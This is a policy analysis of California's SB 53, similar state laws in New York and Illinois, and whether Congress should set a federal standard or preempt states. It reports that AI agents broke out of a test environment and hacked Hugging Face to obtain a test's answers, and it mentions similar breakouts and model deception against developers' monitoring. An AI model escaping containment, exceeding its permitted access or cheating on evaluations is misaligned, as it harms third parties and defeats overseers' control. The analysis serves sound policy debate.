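# Should California's SB 53 become the federal standard for frontier AI?

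## What California's law requires and how it came about

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and some legislators want Congress to adopt similar national rules. Whether Congress should do so depends on whether requiring disclosure is an adequate response to these risks and whether a federal rule should displace state laws, two questions that people often conflate.

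Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Much of its effect depends on its definitions, which appear in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the enacted statute.

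### Who the law covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

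The Act would cover a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on 20 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^26. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.9 × 10^26, just under the threshold. But the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another 0.2 × 10^26 operations of that would bring the model over the threshold. The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. If it took in $300 million last year, it is a frontier developer with a short list of duties. If it took in $600 million, or belongs to a group that did, all of the Act's duties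 for frontier developers apply.

Outsiders will struggle to do this arithmetic for a real model because the Act does not require anyone to publish training compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), had to use estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That low number probably reflects how little developers publish as much as how few models qualify. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

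"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
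- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share price. The Act does not cover discrimination, mass unemployment or political manipulation.

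### What developers must do

The Act's central requirement is that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it would treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run a copy) and the risks of using its models internally. The company sets its own thresholds, but it violates the Act if it breaks its own framework. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

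A developer must publish the second document, the transparency report, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Many labs already publish a "system card" with each model, and one that contains this information meets this requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

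The Act does not require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

Frontier developers of any size must also report each critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

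- **Compromised weights:** "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", where this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Realized catastrophe:** "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception of the developer:** a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" which that developer has in place, provided that this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and that the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

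Apart from deception, every item on the list requires harm to have happened already. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this provision. The developer also wouldn't have to report losing control of a model that injured no one and did less than catastrophic damage, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way described. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed.

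The whistleblower provisions protect a fairly small group of employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law. A frontier developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or use a contract to prevent such a report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

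The Attorney General enforces the law and can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Frontier developers below the threshold must also report incidents, but these penalties don't apply to them.

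The Act also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. California treats the developer as compliant with the state's incident-reporting rules while it meets that standard, and as violating the Act if it does not. Because guidance documents qualify, federal guidance with no legal force of its own could bind a developer that opts in. The clause covers only incident reporting. The framework, transparency report and whistleblower rules still apply regardless of any federal standard, unless Congress preempts them, in which case the Act itself provides that they do not apply.

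### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. His earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It used the same 10^26 threshold, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and also covered costly fine-tuned models. According to CSIS, it would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model and its derivatives, and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also placed duties on auditors and on operators of computing clusters, who would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

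Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Kiowa County Press quotes his objection that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and reports that he worried about curtailing innovation. He also wrote that smaller models might be "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

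He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It set out principles centered on transparency, under the motto "trust but verify", and proposed, among other things, independent third-party evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the report's recommendations into law and as much narrower than its predecessor.

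Wiener kept SB 1047's compute threshold, written safety protocol, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar shift in state bills written after the fight over SB 1047, which put more weight on transparency and less on liability. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that Wiener's new bill at first required no independent audit, gained a duty to retain an outside auditor in July 2025, and had lost it by the final text, which the Senate approved 29 to 8 on September 13. It still requires developers to state how far third parties were involved, but "not at all" appears to be a lawful answer. A late change made the bill stricter by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

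These changes addressed Newsom's complaint about burden but did little about his complaint about size, since SB 53 covers the same very large models and exempts developers with less revenue from most of its duties. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted version includes only a finding that such developers may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The best defense of this modest law is that it is a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without halting the development of a technology of great scientific and economic value.

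### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with a text modeled closely on California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill lost its audit requirement, whistleblower protections and higher fines in the process.

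Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It and New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeat California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. All three laws give developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent danger. They differ mainly in the deadlines for reporting other incidents, who checks on developers and the penalties for repeated violations.

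| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
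| State body receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole Act, if the federal standard requires audits |

New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The gap is effectively wider because the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days run from discovery. (CSIS lists Illinois at 15 days, but the enacted text sets the deadline at 72 hours.) New York also gave its new office broad power to make rules, which California did not give its own agency. Large developers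 must file a disclosure statement with the New York office to operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay the office's running costs.

Illinois made the largest addition by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including the rule that it follow its own framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The statute does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

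CSIS's wider comparison covers nine frameworks: SB 1047, the three enacted state laws, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and mitigate their models' risks. They differ more in what they cover. The EU applies its strictest duties to models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the American threshold, and its AI Office can designate smaller models too. It also includes risks to society such as large-scale manipulation. The three state laws, though, now have nearly the same scope. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), identifies the same common core in them: transparency,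 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

CSIS attributes the agreement among these texts to people as much as to policies. The same handful of companies, many of the same advocacy groups and some of the same academics worked on several of them, and state legislators coordinated with one another. The most demanding proposals failed, and the ones that resembled what leading companies already did became law. For Congress, this is good evidence of what can pass but much weaker evidence that disclosure works, because New York and Illinois adopted California's model before it had produced much of a record, and CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator.

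Lawyers and analysts also disagree about whether three similar laws amount to one standard. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw New York's law as harmonizing with California's rather than adding to a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a de facto national standard already, since developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois Act as part of an emerging patchwork. The first two views fit the definitions and basic documents better. They fit the audit requirement less well, because a developer that satisfies California and New York will still have to hire an auditor for Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

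## Whether disclosure is enough to control catastrophic risk

### The case for disclosure

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench policies that don't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by making companies produce evidence now that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check their claims.

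This argument depends on four premises:

- Developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models.
- A company behaves differently once the law binds it to commitments it has published.
- Outsiders can check what the company publishes.
- The evidence reaches lawmakers while they can still act on it.

The premises depend on one another. A developer's expertise does little for the public if nobody can check the developer's statements, and accurate evidence can help prevent a catastrophe only if it arrives beforehand.

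Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and don't claim that it is sufficient. They want California to develop stronger outside evaluation, make sure officials hear about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Some of them have ties to the law they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 state report that introduced "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

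### What the California law leaves out

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also considers SB 53 a good first step. But in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it argues that a national law would need verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and a way to update the rules, and that SB 53 has none of these.

ARI objects that the Act binds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them. The Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the 2025 state report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which drew on the tobacco industry's record of distorting public understanding of the evidence. AI developers, too, may well know the most about their products and still not be candid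 about them.

SB 53 gives government bodies little power to verify what companies claim, although Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers them to do so. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives and the Attorney General can sue, but the Act doesn't authorize either to inspect a model or order a test. Illinois's annual audits will fill part of this gap from 2028.

Whistleblowers matter more without audits, but the Act's protections for them are narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had restricted who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Employees who don't qualify must rely on general state law, which helps if the company has broken the law, but much less if it is doing something dangerous but legal.

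ARI objects that a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This may overstate companies' freedom. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court might find that a document with no protocols doesn't qualify. But the Act doesn't specify how good the protocols must be. ARI also says that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. That is true unless the company has promised to do so in its framework. Such a promise is binding, but the company can change it as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

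The main reply to this objection is the evidence dilemma. If nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a minimum standard could lock in the wrong ones. ARI would keep the details out of statute by having federal agencies develop standards through a formal process that draws on companies' existing best practices. As a model of a substantive duty, it pointed to the original version of New York's RAISE Act, since repealed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

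The lack of a way to update the rules would matter more in a federal law than in a state one. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules. The final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. This is tolerable in California because the legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, and most need only a simple majority and the governor's signature. SB 53 became law only a year after SB 1047 was vetoed. In Congress, a bill must pass the House, usually win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then get the president's signature. ARI notes that changing a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement that it needs to change.

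If Congress wrote the threshold of 10^26 operations into federal law, and developers then learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. ARI proposes letting an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what frameworks must contain and which incidents developers must report. But an agency with this power could also loosen the rules without a vote in Congress.

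SB 53 also gives the state no power to act in an emergency. ARI wants federal experts to have the legal authority to respond if they learn that a catastrophe is under way or about to happen. SB 1047 took a related approach by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. According to FPF, critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Their objection is much stronger for models whose weights are public than for those that run only on the developer's servers, because a developer can't recall copies that other people hold.

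### The Hugging Face incident

These arguments were mostly hypothetical until July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. During an internal cybersecurity test, they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, essentially to steal the answers. The broadcaster KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that it involved about 700 agents.

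OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to tell California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. The reason was not that the models were in testing or that one was unreleased. Incident reports must say whether the event involved internal use, as AGORA's copy of the statute shows, so unreleased models count too. The obstacle was the list of four reportable events, three of which require actual harm:

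- Compromised weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but there were no reports of anyone being hurt.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk has materialized. The agents' conduct fits two of the forms in the definition, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But there were no reports of casualties or damage on the scale that the definition requires.
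- Deception of the developer requires no injury, so it comes closest. The Act excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one tested hacking ability. However, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment subverts controls, but it isn't necessarily deceptive.

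A regulator could arguably have read the deception clause as covering an attempt to cheat on the developer's own test. But whether the state learned of a major breach would still have depended on how it interpreted the word "deceptive".

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under these rules, and notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. It also warns that future incidents may not be reportable, so copying the European rule would not close every gap.

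The incident is strong evidence that California's list of reportable events is too narrow, but weaker evidence against disclosure as a strategy, since a broader list would have covered it. Still, the public learned of the breach because the victim detected it and OpenAI then identified its own models. If a company's agents broke into a less watchful victim, the company could lawfully keep quiet. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that those didn't trigger the law either.

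Constantin also describes a breakout by OpenAI's agents that lasted months before the hack. If OpenAI didn't notice it, a stricter reporting rule would not have helped, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Developers may not know what their models are doing, even if they know more about them than anyone else. Requiring developers to monitor models in testing would address this problem more directly than requiring them to report what they find.

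### OpenAI's framework and the state's investigation

SB 53 did give outsiders published commitments to check. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model in four risk categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards the model needed.

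OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category. It did publish evaluations under a different internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face incident had just illustrated.

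OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. That makes the newer document a guide to OpenAI's practices, but SB 53 makes a company's framework binding. OpenAI might still have a defense if it carried out the promised assessments in another form. It could not rely on the Act's exception for good-faith statements, because that exception doesn't excuse failing to follow the framework.

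The complaint partly supports the premise that outsiders can check what companies publish. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, compared a promise by OpenAI with three system cards and found something missing, but it could not determine from those documents whether the evaluations OpenAI did run were sound. The case shows that companies have an incentive to be vague. OpenAI is vulnerable because it promised something specific, and a vaguer framework would have left much less to check. The penalties may also be too small to change conduct much. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers in each release.

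California Attorney General Rob Bonta has served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the investigation began in September and that the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. The state can therefore demand information about an event that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report. But it did so only after the incident was public, and opening an investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

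The state may since have gone further by suing OpenAI. *California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards allowed autonomous AI agents* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post written by ChatGPT, says that the state sued on November 16. Such a post is weak evidence for so important a step, and a lawsuit would not establish a violation. There were no reports of a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

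### Whether the evidence arrives in time

The Hugging Face incident quickly changed what companies and politicians asked for. On August 21, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

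OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The definition requires neither an injury nor $1 billion in damage, so it would fix the main defect that the Hugging Face incident exposed. It would still exclude cases where a model disabled its developer's monitoring or copied itself within the developer's own network, since no third party would be involved. A law about loss of control ought to cover these warning signs.

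The company also has commercial reasons to ask for stricter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the executive Darren Kimura's view that competitors may find the costs harder to absorb. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This concern would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's do. It justifies examining OpenAI's wording carefully, but not leaving the reporting gap open.

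Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In early September, he and legislators from New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior "a warning shot" and asked the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They were asking for voluntary cooperation even though all three states already had frontier AI laws.

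Newsom moved next. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. His office summarized them in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

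- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- They would report more kinds of incidents and develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

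The plan responds to ARI's objections about verification, standards and emergency powers. Two laws that Newsom had already signed lay some of the groundwork by creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. But the plan is a set of recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The plan's baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so they may draw the same complaint Newsom made about SB 1047, that it was too burdensome.

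California's response offers some encouragement to supporters of starting with disclosure. The state went from a serious incident to a detailed plan for stronger rules in four months, and it had not committed in 2025 to technical standards that it might now regret. But with this plan, the state that wrote the first disclosure law also admits that disclosure is not enough. The evidence that changed its position came mainly from Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's account and outside investigators, not from reports that SB 53 required.

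The Act will soon produce its first public evidence. The first yearly incident summary is due from January 1, 2027, along with the Attorney General's similar summary of whistleblower reports. The incident summary may not include the Hugging Face incident, which led California to reconsider its law, because that incident fell below the reporting threshold.

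## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

California can carry out its November 2026 plan only if Congress leaves states free to regulate frontier AI. Congress could restrict the states in several ways, and people who call for "one national standard" often don't say which they mean.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

In June 2025, Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, introduced a bill that would require major developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Suppose Congress copies SB 53 into federal law, without an audit requirement, and Michigan then passes its bill.

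If the federal law is a floor, Michigan can still require audits, so developers follow the federal rules everywhere and also hire an auditor to meet Michigan's requirement. If it is a ceiling, Michigan can't enforce its audit requirement, and Illinois can't enforce the one it has scheduled from 2028. Developers must still publish frameworks and report incidents under federal law.

If Congress passed a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them, Michigan couldn't require audits and California couldn't enforce SB 53. Until the moratorium ended, no American law aimed at frontier AI would require developers to publish a safety framework or follow it.

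### The arguments for override

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, has argued for limiting states' power to regulate AI. Two of its staff, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and leave states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025). He asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models outright and have CAISI, the federal AI testing center, oversee those labs and models. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says Meta has been among the companies lobbying hardest to block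 state AI laws.

Supporters of override mainly argue that AI is a national market, that differing state laws are costly, that large states end up governing everyone, and that delay helps China.

Frontier AI is a national market, since a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere. Thierer adds that federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that states lack, which would help them judge whether a model could assist a weapons program. This is a good reason for Congress to make a rule, but a weaker reason to make states wait for one. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that the Constitution leaves matters of national economic and political stability to the federal government alone, so states must wait even if Congress doesn't act. On that view, nobody may regulate catastrophic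 risk until Congress agrees on a rule. Yet states have long regulated national industries such as insurance.

Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending in September 2025, over 130 of them in New York. State regulation expanded further in 2026, according to a report by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026). The evidence on cost is mostly about laws that don't target frontier AI. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, cite a forecast that Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination would cost the state's tech sector $5.5 billion in output. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

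None of these figures measures the cost of a law like SB 53. Colorado's law covered businesses that use algorithms for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, the kind of company Perault and Ramaswamy expect to cope with compliance.

The frontier laws also conflict much less than you might expect from the number of bills. A company can obey the California, New York and Illinois laws if it meets the shortest deadline for each kind of incident and uses one framework for all three states. New York's fees and Illinois's audits add to the burden but don't contradict the other laws. The most likely problem is that three agencies could interpret the same words differently. For example, New York might decide that a breach like the one at Hugging Face involved deceiving the developer and so had to be reported, while California might decide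 that it involved no deception. A cautious company could report such a breach to both states.

New York's and California's laws might easily have diverged. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in July 2025 that New York's bill, unlike California's, would bar the release of unreasonably risky models. That September, Governor Hochul complained that it was "hard when one state has a set of rules" and another has its own (quoted in Thierer). Three months later she signed New York's law, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's. States can therefore make their laws more consistent without help from Congress, although nothing requires the next state to do so.

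Conflicting state technical standards would be harder to reconcile than conflicting disclosure rules. Frazier points out that labs can't afford a separate training run for each of the 50 states, and each run may last months, so one state's rules about training would change the model that everyone gets. SB 53 has no such rules. But California's November plan calls for baseline safety standards, and if another state adopted incompatible ones, the case for a federal law that overrides state standards would become much stronger. That law would need to set serious standards of its own, or it would resolve the conflict by removing protections.

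Critics who complain that large states set AI rules for the whole country are largely right about the facts. Companies won't build a separate model for California, and people in other states can't vote out its legislators. Thierer argues that states can't act as laboratories for policy if one or two of them set national rules. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state is mostly regulating its own companies. People elsewhere also get the documents SB 53 makes companies publish, without losing access to any product. A federal floor wouldn't satisfy Thierer, since California could still add duties with national effects. This is a real argument for a federal ceiling, and it is stronger if those extra duties are demanding.

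Thierer says that allowing a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" early in a race with China. Calvin replies that some of the companies lobbying hardest, such as Meta, aren't focused on the kinds of AI that matter for national security. His reply casts doubt on the companies' motives but doesn't answer Thierer's argument. A better reply is that SB 53 causes little delay, because nobody has to approve a model before its release and many developers already wrote similar documents. The law also makes large developers explain how they protect their model weights, which a Chinese competitor would gain a great deal by stealing. Thierer's argument is stronger against California's newer proposals, which could delay a release or cap research.

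Many safety and consumer groups want a federal floor. On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published. The signatories wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The letter doesn't address what should happen if two states' technical standards conflict.

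### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money to help it qualify for a budget bill. His fellow Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri publicly opposed it.

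Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Thierer welcomed it as a path forward, but Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

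Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Their attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise promised to "look for other places" for it, The New Republic reported.

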